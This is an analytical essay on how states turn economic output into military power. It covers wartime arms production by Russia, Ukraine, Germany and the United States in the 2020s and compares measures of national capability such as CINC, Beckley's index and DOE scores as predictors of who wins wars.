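The Soviet case supports Zakaria more strongly. Without asking voters, Soviet leaders could take a larger share of output than any American president could have obtained from Congress in peacetime. But this power does not explain why they used it on weapons. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) doubted that foreign threats could explain two decades of steady increases in military spending while the economy was slowing. He put more weight on the leaders' own priorities and on a decision-making system that kept those priorities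 in place. This is a problem for Mearsheimer, who expects states to adjust their spending to what they gain from it.

West Germany and Japan are hard to explain with Zakaria's argument if it is extended from influence abroad to the size of armies, a step he did not take, because both had capable governments that collected taxes efficiently. Mearsheimer's account fits them better up to 1990, because American protection made large independent forces less useful and the Soviet threat still gave West Germany a reason to keep a big army. But he also expects great powers to seek as much power as they can. In 1990 he warned that Germany might want nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and by 2021 it had not sought them. He could reply that American troops had stayed, so we don't know what Germany would do without them.

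In 2021, German governments at all levels collected about 40% of national output in taxes and social contributions, and spent less than 4% of that revenue on the armed forces. Germany could have paid for much larger forces, and it began to do so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

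## How well are states turning industry into arms in the 2020s?

Russia, Ukraine and the NATO countries have all multiplied their output of artillery shells since 2022, and Ukraine has built an industry that made nearly five million drones in 2025. Production of tanks, guided missiles and warships has been much harder to speed up. Many of the figures come from governments at war or from companies that sell weapons, so it helps to check them against one another.

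### Russian shells

Russia produced about 400,000 rounds of heavy ammunition in 2021 and 7 million in 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million rounds | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

*Estonian estimates for ammunition of 100 millimetres or more.*

The 2025 total includes 3.4 million howitzer shells, 2.3 million mortar rounds, 0.8 million shells for tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and 0.5 million rockets. Most of the growth until 2023 came from restarting idle capacity, and after that it came mainly from new investment.

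Some of these rounds are probably refurbished Soviet ones. *Red Star Rising* (Connolly 2026), a study funded by the American military, describes the 7 million as production and refurbishment combined. *Explosive growth* (Zayakin 2026) uses freight records to estimate that Russia's output of explosives had only tripled since before the war, while the Estonian figure for ammunition rose more than seventeenfold. So wide a gap suggests that many of the rounds were refurbished, or that factories filled them with stored or imported explosives, though the two figures need not match because explosives also go into bombs and missiles.

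Russia's lead over the West in shells is smaller than some comparisons suggest. *No Solvency, No Security*, an American Affairs article by an employee of the American arms company Anduril, compares 4.5 million Russian rounds a year with 1.3 million from the United States and Europe. But the Russian figure matches an Estonian estimate for 2024 that includes mortar rounds and rockets, while the Western figure seems to cover only howitzer shells. Connolly cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia made about 2 million howitzer shells that year, and an American general's estimate that it could make 3 million. Russia's lead in howitzer shells was therefore probably between 1.5 and 2.3 to one.

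The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2024) estimated that Russia made about 600,000 rounds of new ammunition in 2022, roughly as many as the United States and the EU combined. Western output then grew more slowly than Russia's. The EU aimed to be able to make 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025, and American factories were making about 40,000 a month that year. Even if the EU had met its target and run its plants at full capacity, the two together would have made about 2.5 million a year, compared with Russia's 3.4 million.

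It is less clear whether Russia makes enough ammunition for its own army. Russian forces fire 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day, or about 4 to 5 million a year, which is less than the Estonian estimate of Russian output. Yet Russia has imported 5 to 7 million rounds from North Korea and Iran since 2023, and Ukrainian officials say North Korean ammunition made up about half of what Russia fired in the second half of 2025. Zayakin takes the imports as evidence that Russian factories cannot meet the army's needs.

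These estimates are hard to reconcile. If Russia fired about 2.3 million rounds in those six months and half were North Korean, it used only about a third of what its own factories made. Either it was storing most of its new ammunition in the middle of a war, or it was making fewer usable rounds than the Estonian service believes. The service does think Russia was storing some of it.

### How many of Russia's tanks are new?

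Most of the tanks Russia has sent to replace its losses came from Soviet-era storage. Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian news site, estimated in June that Russia had started the war with 3,000 tanks in service, lost about 4,400 and built about 1,000. Another 5,100 in storage had been worth restoring, and most of those had already been repaired or were awaiting repair. That would leave Russia with 3,000 − 4,400 + 1,000 + 5,100 = 4,700 tanks, more than it had at the start.

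On these figures, five out of six replacements were old tanks. Russia built about 230 new tanks a year and lost about 1,000, so new production covered less than a quarter of its losses.

Estimates of how many new tanks Russia builds vary widely. The T-90M is the only modern tank it makes in quantity. According to Militarnyi's *CIT Analysts*, the military analyst Michael Kofman thought that Russia had built only 28 to 30 in 2024 and converted about 60 more from older T-90s. The Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), which investigates the Russian military from open sources, pointed out that the factory could build up to 140 tanks a year in the 2010s while also making kits for assembly in India. CIT estimated that output was over 200 in 2024 and possibly approaching a rate of 250 to 300 a year.

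CIT's argument shows what the factory could make, which is weaker evidence of what it did make. The gap between CIT's and Kofman's estimates also affects projections of future output. *Inside Russia’s 2026–2036 Tank Fleet Modernization and Buildup Plans* (Frontelligence Insight, 2025) describes Russian documents containing a plan to raise output of the T-90M and a newer version by nearly 80 per cent between 2024 and 2028. That would mean about 160 tanks a year on Kofman's figures, including conversions, and at least 360 on CIT's.

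Western countries build few tanks too. Trench Art's *Russia Builds Hundreds of New T-90M Tanks* reports that the only American tank plant makes a few dozen Abrams a year, down from 90 in the early 2020s. Germany ordered 123 new Leopard 2s in 2023 and 2024, for delivery by 2030.

Russia's stocks of tanks and armoured vehicles are running down, though more slowly than Ukrainian intelligence predicted. In July 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a Ukrainian forecast that they would run out by the end of that year. They did not, partly because Russia was taking fewer vehicles out of storage. But in Euromaidan Press' *Russia runs out of T-72Bs to refurbish and is now cannibalizing T-72As* (2026), the military expert Oleksander Kovalenko says the main tank factory has not delivered a T-72B from long-term storage since the middle of 2025. Repair plants have turned to T-72As from the 1970s.

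Russia has also replaced more than 9,000 lost troop carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, mostly from storage. It loses about 2,400 a year and builds about 900, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Russians replaced more than 9,000 destroyed vehicles* (2026). Once the stored vehicles are gone, the fleet will shrink by about 1,500 a year unless losses fall or production rises.

Russia also takes barrels from old guns to replace those worn out by heavy firing. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of howitzers in storage fell from 4,400 to 2,200 for the D-30 and from 600 to 150 for the Msta-B. Connolly notes that making new barrels takes the same machine tools and skilled workers as making new guns.

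### Russian missiles and drones

Russia had no comparable stock of old missiles to refurbish, so most of its missiles have to be new. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, gave these estimates in October 2026.

| Missile | Made per month | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | 80 (target) | under 100 |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | up to 65 | about 115 |
| RM-48U, an air-defence missile adapted to hit ground targets | about 40 | up to 400 |
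| Kalibr cruise missile | 29 | over 450 |
| Onyx anti-ship missile | about 8 | over 600 |
| Zircon hypersonic missile | about 4 | over 120 |

*Estimates from NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). The Onyx and Zircon rates are averages for January to July.*

These add up to about 225 a month, which agrees with UA.News' *Russia produces more than 200 missiles each month* (2026), although both reports rely on HUR. The agency has an interest in stressing the threat, but its stock figures hardly changed between July and October despite heavy Russian attacks. This suggests that Russia was firing missiles about as fast as it made them.

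Missile production has grown little in the past year. In mid-2025 HUR had already put output of Iskander-M and Kh-101 missiles at 60 to 70 a month each. Drone production has grown much faster. Estonian intelligence thought Russia could make up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025. These are cheap one-way attack aircraft of Iranian design, which Russia calls Gerans. By October 2026 HUR put total drone output at about 10,000 a month, including some 4,000 with jet engines, 2,000 of the older propeller type, and many unarmed plywood and foam decoys. President Zelensky had said in January that Russia could build 500 a day, or 15,000 a month. That figure now looks too high, or it may describe peak capacity.

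### What does Russia's military budget buy?

Europe spends far more on its forces than Russia does, but Russia pays less for soldiers and weapons. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, estimated that Europe's military spending in 2024 was $457 billion at market exchange rates, 3.1 times Russia's $146 billion. At purchasing power parity, which values spending by what it buys at home, Russia's figure rises to about $462 billion, slightly more than Europe's.

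That comparison adjusts only Russia's spending for lower prices. Prices in Poland, Romania and much of Europe are also lower than in the United States. If European prices were on average a quarter below American ones, Europe's $457 billion would buy what $609 billion buys in America, and Europe would lead Russia by about 1.3 to one. The adjustment also overstates what Russia can buy, because it uses prices across the whole economy and Russia gets no discount on imported chips and machine tools. The real gap is probably larger than 1.3 to one, but much smaller than 3.1 to one.

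Shell prices are a more direct test. The Russian army pays less than 100,000 roubles (about €1,050) for an older type of 152-millimetre shell, which the Estonian service says is several times cheaper than a similar Western one. In 2025 Russia spent about €10.6 billion on 7 million rounds, an average of roughly €1,500 each.

The official price leaves out part of the cost. The state-owned factories earn little or nothing on shells and depend on regular subsidies, as Soviet arms factories did in the 1980s. Many defence companies owe their suppliers money, some are losing money on contracts they signed before prices rose, and by early 2026 they were paying more than 20 per cent a year in interest on working-capital loans. But even if the true cost of a shell were double the official price, it would be about €2,100, probably still less than most Western shells cost.

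### How did Ukraine make five million drones?

Ukraine makes most of its small attack drones from the parts that hobbyists use to build racing drones. A typical one has a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors, a circuit board to keep it stable, a battery, a radio, and a camera that sends live video to the pilot's goggles. Workers solder the electronics, test the drone and attach an explosive charge. A workshop can do this with a few benches and 3D printers. If a Russian missile destroys one workshop, hundreds of others are still working.

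At first, Ukrainian volunteers assembled drones in flats and garages from parts they bought online. From 2023 the government made it easier for small firms to take part by removing import duties on drone parts, shortening the approval process for new models, and allowing makers a profit of up to 25 per cent. Front-line units also ordered directly from workshops and told them when Russian jamming had made a radio frequency useless. A small firm could then change the radio within weeks. Design changes had been much harder for Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, where each one meant altering the production line.

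Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credits drones with up to 70 per cent of the weapons and equipment destroyed in the war.

The drones partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of shells, which has since eased. Ukraine made very few shells in 2024, when Russia was firing several times as many. By December 2026 it needed about a million a year and made half of them itself, according to Axe (2026), *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*. A Czech-led buying scheme supplied most of the rest.

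Most of the motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards originally came from China, which has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023. Ukrainian firms responded by making more parts themselves, and in 2025 one delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained no Chinese components. The materials inside the parts are harder to replace. Drone motors need permanent magnets, and Chinese factories make at least 90% of them, according to Vision of Humanity. In 2025 China also tightened its export controls on rare earths, the metals in many of these magnets.

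Russia depends on China as well. Estonian intelligence estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of the foreign parts in Russia's arms industry arrived through China, many of them originally Western. Both countries would therefore suffer if China stopped selling them drone parts, but China could also cut off only one.

### Germany since 2022

Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion special fund for Germany's armed forces. Parliament had to amend the constitution to create it, because its "debt brake" normally limits the federal structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP.

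The ministry could not sign contracts as fast as the fund made money available. It spent nothing from the fund in 2022 and only about €6 billion in 2023. Some early orders also went badly. In December 2022 the ministry ordered about 20,000 digital radios, then found that it had not properly planned how to fit them into its many types of vehicle.

In March 2025 Germany's parliament changed the debt brake so that defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the borrowing limit. GDP is about €4,300 billion, so if the government spends 3.5 per cent of it on defence, or €150 billion, only the first €43 billion counts and the other €107 billion can be borrowed. The planned defence budget for 2026, including the special fund, was about €108 billion, up from €47 billion in 2021. In December 2025 the parliamentary budget committee approved roughly €50 billion of military contracts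 in a single day.

Delivery times have depended on whether the weapon was already in production. Germany ordered the Arrow 3 missile-defence system from Israel in 2023 and put the first part into service in December 2025. The American F-35 fighters it ordered in December 2022 are not due to arrive in Germany until 2027.

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, began building a shell factory at Unterlüß in Lower Saxony in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. The company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025 and to reach full production of 350,000 a year in 2027, about three years after construction began. It started building a few months before Germany signed a framework contract for shells worth up to €8.5 billion, although it had already received smaller orders.

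Germany's car and rail industries have spare plants and workers, but arms makers have taken over few large plants so far. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over Alstom's train factory in Görlitz. It planned to keep about half of the 700 workers and have them make parts for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Welding a rail carriage is fairly similar to welding an armoured hull. The same month, Rheinmetall said it would switch its own car-parts plants in Berlin and Neuss mainly to military work.

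A whole car plant is harder to reuse, because a modern one is set up to build hundreds of cars a day, while Germany is buying a few dozen tanks a year. Rheinmetall's chief executive said in March 2025 that Volkswagen's factory in Osnabrück, which is due to stop making cars in 2027, would be very suitable for armoured vehicles. But most of the plant would stand idle unless orders become much larger.

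### What causes the delays?

Cazalet (2026) argues in *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* that the slowest part of an industrial system determines how much it can produce. If a country can make 100,000 shell bodies a month but has explosives for only 60,000, buying more metal presses won't increase its output of finished shells. The slowest part has differed between countries and has changed as governments removed earlier obstacles.

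A lack of money was the main problem for arms production in Germany before 2022, and it is becoming one in Russia. The Estonian service expects output to stagnate in 2026 in much of Russia's defence industry, except in fields such as ammunition, precision weapons and drones.

**Contracts** then became the main obstacle in much of Europe. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but delivered only about half on time. Companies had said they would not build new factories without long-term orders, because they expected demand to fall when the war ended. American firms had the same worry before 1941. In 2025, Lockheed Martin could build 96 interceptors a year for the American THAAD missile-defence system, but the US government was due to receive only 12, with other buyers taking some of the rest.

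The supply of **explosives and propellant** limits shell production almost everywhere. The EU spent about €500 million on expanding ammunition production, roughly three quarters of it on these two materials. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the plant it ordered in 2024 is not due to open until 2028.

Russia has solved part of this problem by using its paper industry. Gunpowder contains nitrocellulose, which Russian factories used to make from Central Asian cotton. Since 2023 they have also learned to make it from Russian wood and flax. But they still need concentrated nitric acid, which comes in large quantities from only two plants, at Berezniki and Novomoskovsk. Both belong to fertiliser companies that the EU had not sanctioned by early 2026, for fear of raising world food prices.

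**Skilled labour** is scarcest in Russia. Unemployment there was only 2.2 per cent in mid-2025, according to SIPRI (2026), so arms factories have to take workers from other employers or from the army. Germany has more workers available, because its car industry cut about 50,000 jobs in the year to June 2025. But some skills are rare even when workers are plentiful. When the American company Raytheon expanded production of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile in 2023, it brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach younger ones how to build the missile. American naval shipyards also lose about half of their new workers within a year.

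**Certification** slows down new suppliers. Engineers have to test a shell with each type of gun and propellant charge, because a mistake can kill the crew or send the shell off course. Approving a second supplier of rocket motors may take years. Ukraine can approve a drone quickly because a faulty one costs a few hundred dollars and usually harms nobody on its own side.

Failures in quality checks seem to have disrupted Russia's missile production. Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) says whole batches of Kh-101 missiles had to go back to the factory because some did not separate properly from their bombers. It also says Russia has suspended production of the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, because it kept missing its targets.

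Sanctions add a delay that only Russia faces. The Estonian service traced a machine tool that took seven months to travel from Taiwan to a Russian customer. Middlemen in China replaced the brand label, sent the machine on by rail and, once it was in Russia, put the original label back.

### American missiles and interceptors

The United States can use up its best missiles much faster than it can replace them. In June 2025, it fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors in twelve days while helping defend Israel from Iran. At the 12 a year it was then due to receive, replacing them would have taken at least eight years. Even if Lockheed Martin had delivered every interceptor it could build to the United States, replacing them would have taken between 12 and 19 months.

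The Patriot system's main interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, is in similar demand. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 to all its customers combined in 2025. HUR thinks Russia can make up to 110 ballistic missiles a month, and defenders often fire two interceptors at each one. Firing two at each of 110 missiles would take 220 interceptors a month, or 2,640 a year, more than four times the 2025 output. Ukraine does not try to stop every missile, but other countries also want Patriot interceptors.

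In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the American government to raise Patriot interceptor output to 2,000 a year over seven years, and THAAD interceptor output to 400 a year. The timetable is long because each interceptor needs a rocket motor and a seeker (the sensor that guides it to the target) from specialist firms that must also expand.

Forces can use attack weapons just as quickly. Vision of Humanity reports that American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Those strikes involved different kinds of weapon, so their number cannot be compared directly with the production of any one missile. But *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, an article in the Security and Strategy Journal, cites a projection that American forces would run out of precision munitions after eight days of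 war over Taiwan.

Shell production has grown more, from about 14,000 a month before the war in Ukraine to about 40,000 in 2025. The army had hoped to reach 100,000 a month by October of that year.

Anduril instead tries to design weapons that ordinary factories can make. In an American Affairs article, the company says that nearly 90 per cent of the parts in its products are commercially available, and that its Barracuda cruise missile takes half as long to build as competing designs. If the company's claims about its own products hold up in mass production, such designs would remove some of the delay caused by specialist suppliers, but a Barracuda still needs explosives and does not do the job of an interceptor.

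### Does China have 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity?

The claim that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States appears in both the Anduril article and the Security and Strategy Journal. The Anduril article traces it to a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that the military news site TWZ published in July 2023. The slide put China's capacity at about 23.2 million tons a year and the United States' at less than 100,000 tons. Dividing 23.2 million by 100,000 gives 232.

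The figure mainly reflects the size of the two countries' merchant shipbuilding industries. China builds a large share of the world's tankers, bulk carriers and container ships, while the United States builds almost no large merchant ships. The American total is so small that a few orders can change the ratio substantially. The largest container ships measure about 235,000 gross tons (a unit of volume), so building one a year would more than triple the American figure and cut the ratio to about 70 to 1.

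Other measures give China a much smaller lead.

| Measure | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|
| Shipbuilding capacity, 2023 | 232 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 9 |
| Warships built, 2025 | 3.3 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2025 | just over 2 |

*Robots from Vision of Humanity; the rest from American Affairs.*

The ratio of 3.3 for warships is the best guide to the current naval race, though it doesn't account for the ships' size or quality. Merchant yards would matter more in a long war. Some Chinese yards build both merchant ships and warships, so they could move workers, docks and cranes from one to the other. They could also repair damaged ships and replace lost freighters, as American yards did in the Second World War. But a warship also needs radars, missiles, military engines and a trained crew, which merchant yards don't supply. Nobody knows how fast China could convert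 its yards to military work, because it has not yet needed to.

In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) worry that China might start a war because it expects to outproduce the United States. They compare this with Japan's mistaken belief in 1941 that American mobilisation would take years. An exaggerated ratio of Chinese to American production could therefore be dangerous if Chinese leaders believed it, and so could complacency in the United States.

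China can more easily turn its advantage in small drones into military power, since its firms already make most of the world's civilian drones and their parts. Estimates of American drone output in 2025 range from 20,000 to 100,000, a small fraction of what Ukraine makes. The Anduril article cites American analysts who think China could make a billion armed drones a year without slowing its economy.

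A billion drones a year from China is hard to believe. If each carried one kilogram of explosive, they would need a million tonnes a year. Connolly mentions a new Russian plant that should make 6,000 tonnes a year, so China would need about 170 such plants for its drones alone. It would also need four billion motors. Ten million drones would still be twice what Ukraine made in 2025, and would need only 10,000 tonnes of explosive.

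### Which civilian industries converted quickly?

The electronics industry converted to arms production fastest, because a small attack drone is almost the same product as a civilian one. Within about three years, Ukraine went from making drones in garage workshops to making millions a year. Russia's pulp producers also adapted quickly, because they could sell gunpowder factories much the same material they had sold to paper makers.

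Metalworking plants have taken longer, but the train factory at Görlitz suggests that they can switch in two or three years if the new products are similar to the old ones. So far, the German car industry has helped arms production more through its workers than through its assembly lines. This is due at least as much to a lack of large orders as to any technical obstacle. American car plants had far larger orders in 1942.

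Civilian industry has done little to speed up the production of interceptors or high explosives. Ordinary factories make nothing close to a missile seeker or a solid rocket motor, and the plants that make these parts take years to expand. Tank production has also changed little, because Russia has relied on Soviet stocks and Western countries have not ordered enough to justify mass production.

Russia's shell production falls between these extremes. Russia raised output within two years mainly because it had kept old ammunition plants that it could restart. Germany had few such plants, so Rheinmetall had to build one. Keeping spare factories costs money in peacetime and makes an arms industry look inefficient, but in the 2020s it has saved about as much time as any conversion of civilian industry except for drones.

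## How well does economic strength predict who wins?

The side with more output won both world wars. But Britain and France together had a larger economy than Germany when France fell in 1940, and the United States failed in Vietnam against one of the poorest countries in Asia. Economic strength predicts the winner best in long wars in which both sides commit all the resources they can. Most wars are shorter or more limited, and most armed disputes never become wars.

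### How to give a country one score

Most political scientists who test how much economic strength matters measure each country's strength with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). The index comes from Correlates of War, a research project that has collected data on states and their wars since the 1960s.

CINC combines six indicators:

- military expenditure
- military personnel
- energy consumption
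- iron and steel production
- urban population
- total population

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives yearly values for every state from 1816 to 2022. A country's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals, so a country with 6 per cent of the world's steel and none of the other five would score 1 per cent.

Giving every indicator the same weight in every year produces some odd results. In 2022 China made more than half of the world's steel, which added about 9 percentage points to its score. The United States accounted for almost two fifths of world military spending, which added only about 6.5 points to its score. Few people would say that steel production gave China more military power that year than the defence budget gave the United States.

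The data also vary greatly in quality between countries and years, as Correlates of War warns its users. An early version listed 15.2 million Russian soldiers in 2000 instead of 1 million. This typing error added roughly 36 percentage points to Russia's share of the world's soldiers. Each indicator counts for a sixth of the score, so Russia's score rose from 0.05 to 0.11.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per head. He argued that CINC and GDP count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. Those costs are highest in poor countries with large populations, so both measures make such countries look stronger than they are. Beckley could not measure the costs directly across two centuries, so he used GDP per head as a rough way to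 account for them.

In 2020, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed surplus domestic product, a measure that explicitly subtracts one of these costs. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes it as GDP minus the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive.

Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year. Country A has 50 million people and country B has 200 million, so output per head is $20,000 in A and $5,000 in B. Each has 4 per cent of the world's military spending, soldiers, energy use and steel. A has 1 per cent of the world's population and of its urban population, and B has 4 per cent of both. Keeping one person alive costs $1,000 a year.

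| Measure | Country A | Country B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, $ billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| CINC | 3% | 4% | B leads by 1.3 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product, $ billion | 950 | 800 | A leads by 1.2 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 20 million | 5 million | A leads by 4 to 1 |

Beckley's measure and CINC rank the two countries in opposite order. B's extra people raise its score in CINC but lower it in Beckley's measure, because the same output has to support more people.

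Beckley's penalty for a large population is much heavier than the cost of subsistence can justify, so it must also reflect other advantages of being rich. Harrison roughly estimates that in the world wars, countries shifted 19 percentage points more of their output to war for each doubling of income per head, which suggests that these advantages can be large. A has four times B's income per head, or two doublings, so if A shifted 50 per cent of its output to war, B would shift about 12 per cent, giving A a lead of about four to one in output used for war.

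Harrison's figures for 1938 show Beckley's measure doing well in one case and badly in another. China's economy was almost twice the size of Japan's (leaving out Japan's colonies and Manchuria), but Japan's output per head was three times as high. Beckley's measure puts Japan ahead by 1.6 to one, which fits the early years of their war much better than GDP does. It also puts Germany ahead of the Soviet Union by 2.3 to one, although their economies were about equal in size. The Soviet Union won, partly because its government could mobilise a fairly poor country like a rich one, an ability that neither GDP nor population measures.

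### Beckley's tests

Beckley compared his measure with GDP, CINC and other standard measures, using wars and disputes that involved great powers over the past 200 years. Researchers usually define a war as fighting between states that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. A militarised dispute is any case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so it can be as minor as a naval patrol firing warning shots.

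The basic way to test a measure is to check, for each conflict, whether the side with the higher score won. Beckley found that his measure predicted the results more accurately than the standard ones. When he substituted it for the original measures in statistical models from recent journal articles, most of the models fitted their data better.

He supported this with histories of long rivalries, including those of China with Britain and Japan. In the nineteenth century China had a huge population and a very large economy, but it lost repeatedly to smaller, richer countries. Using GDP to predict the winner gives the wrong answer for many of these wars.

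Cases like these help compare the measures because GDP and Beckley's index predict different winners. But China lost several wars in a row with the same weak government and poorly equipped armies, so a measure that explains one defeat will usually explain the others. The results also come from great powers, and a measure that works for Britain and China may do worse for two small neighbours with similar incomes.

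### A harder test

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, which is one country's CINC score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end.

They then built a better predictor from the six indicators behind CINC. They gave the indicators to several machine-learning methods as separate inputs, rather than averaging them, and combined the methods' predictions. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score gives the probability that each side would win a dispute between two particular countries, and the probability of a stalemate.

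A flexible model can fit past disputes very closely by picking up coincidences that will never recur. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They set some disputes aside, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. A model that has fitted only coincidences will predict these badly. The researchers then repeat the process, setting aside different disputes each time, until they have a prediction for every dispute.

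Carroll and Kenkel report that DOE scores are an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. This refers to how much each measure improves on a guess that ignores the two countries' strength. Suppose that 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate, so someone who always predicts a stalemate is right 80 times. If the capability ratio raises this to 81 and DOE scores raise it to 90, DOE scores make ten times the improvement but are right only about a tenth more often.

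DOE scores also changed the result of an earlier study by Reed and colleagues of how states' power and existing benefits affect the chance of conflict. With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had much more power. In 18 other studies of pairs of countries, replacing the standard measure with DOE scores usually improved the fit, including on unseen cases.

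DOE scores use the same data as CINC, so the poor performance of the capability ratio does not mean that material resources are irrelevant. Much of the problem comes from adding them up with equal weights. For instance, soldiers may matter more in a border clash, and steel in a long war. But DOE scores combine several machine-learning methods, which makes them hard to interpret and hard to use to explain why one side is likely to win.

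### Why do the tests disagree?

Beckley's results make economic strength look like a fairly good predictor of victory, while Carroll and Kenkel's make the capability ratio look almost useless. This is partly because the two measures treat population differently. The capability ratio is based on CINC scores, which give population a third of their weight. Beckley's index is GDP multiplied by GDP per head, so at a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's score. Carroll and Kenkel's result is therefore only weak evidence about Beckley's index.

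The two tests also differ in difficulty, because picking the winner of a conflict that somebody won is easier than also predicting whether anybody will win. Most militarised disputes end without a clear victory, often because neither side cared enough to fight on. A country's GDP is almost no help in predicting whether a clash between fishing patrols will end that way. Material strength has more time to take effect in wars between great powers.

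Finally, a better fit to the data used to build a model is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new cases. This matters for the journal analyses that Beckley re-ran, but less for his count of winners, because his formula has no weights that he could have adjusted to fit the results.

*The Balance of Power and War* says that the many measures compared are all strongly correlated, and that switching from one to another is unlikely to change most research very much. This is compatible with the other findings. Any sensible measure puts the United States far above Fiji, and comparisons like that produce a high correlation. The measures differ on closer pairs, such as Germany and the Soviet Union in 1941, where the winner is hardest to predict.

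### States choose their wars

A record of wars leaves out cases where one side gave way without fighting, so it can make strength look less useful than it is.

Suppose a strong state makes demands on 100 weaker ones. Seventy give in at once. The other 30 refuse because they have mountains to hide in, a powerful ally or a cause their people will die for, and the strong state wins only 18 of the 30 wars that follow. Someone who studies only the wars will find that the stronger side won 60 per cent of the time, even though it got its way in 88 of the 100 cases.

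Selection can also have the opposite effect. If strong states attack only when they are sure of a quick victory, the record will contain many easy wins, and strength will look like a better predictor of victory than it would be in a war chosen at random. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because nobody records all the demands that governments considered but never made.

Databases of disputes include more of the cases that stopped short of war, but they are selective too. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, describes a database of international crises since the end of the First World War. It includes a case only if leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. It leaves out border incidents and hostile speeches that came to nothing. These criteria make the cases easier to compare,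 but they also exclude disputes in which a state quietly backed down before a crisis developed.

The textbook chapter has a result that may reflect this kind of selection. It uses CINC scores to study armed confrontations between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. The stronger country in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, yet very unequal pairs have fewer confrontations than evenly matched ones. On its estimates, if one country has ten times the score of the other, it is about one and a half times as likely to be the one that starts. The author calls the two findings contradictory and confesses that he doesn't know why they differ. But both can be true, because one concerns who starts a fight and the other how often fights happen. If weak states usually give way to much stronger ones, unequal pairs will rarely need to fight, and the stronger side may still start most of the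 fights that do occur. (The effects are small. Even a very lopsided ratio hardly changes the chance of a confrontation in a given year.)

Measures of economic strength also describe potential military power, and most conflicts end before either side has mobilised much of it. Nuclear weapons can stop a richer country from using its potential at all.

### Biddle's modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their forces has largely decided battles since 1917, and that the size of the economy, the number of troops and the quality of weapons are all poor predictors of the results.

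His theory starts from the firepower that appeared in the First World War. Soldiers who stood in the open or advanced in dense lines died in huge numbers. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had learned to survive it, using methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out and moved in small groups from cover to cover, while other troops fired to keep the defenders' heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery protected one another. Defenders hid, spread their positions over many kilometres of depth, and kept much of their force in reserve to send wherever the enemy broke in.

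Troops can greatly reduce their losses to shellfire by spreading out. A shell that is deadly within 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres. If 100 soldiers occupy a field 100 metres square, the shell will catch about 13 of them on average. If they spread over a square kilometre, it will catch 0.13. A better shell with twice the deadly radius would catch about 50 in the crowded field, but only 0.5 in the square kilometre. Better weapons therefore do most damage to troops who are crowded together, and dispersed troops can reduce their losses further by taking cover.

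Biddle's most distinctive claim is that new technology mostly helped armies exploit their opponents' mistakes. As weapons improved during the twentieth century, the gap between armies that used the modern system and armies that didn't grew wider, while the gap between two armies that both used it changed much less.

Many armies have not adopted the modern system because it is difficult and creates political problems. It needs well-trained troops and junior leaders who can make their own decisions, and a dictator who fears a coup may not want such officers. Defence in depth also means giving up some ground at first, which governments and the people who live there dislike.

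Beckley had made a related objection in 2010, arguing that economic development itself explains much of why some armies fight better than others. Rich countries have better-educated recruits and can afford more training, so what looks like skill may largely be a result of wealth. This is probably right when comparing very rich and very poor countries, but it cannot explain why one rich country defeats another.

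### France in 1940

In 1938 Britain and France, without their empires, produced 1.25 times as much as Germany and Austria, on Harrison's figures. Beckley's measure gives them a lead of about 1.3 to one. The Allies also had more tanks and guns at the front. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 4,200 Allied tanks against 2,400 German ones, and about 14,000 guns against 7,400. Germany had more modern aircraft in the battle, but no other count of equipment would have led anyone to predict that France would ask for an armistice within six weeks.

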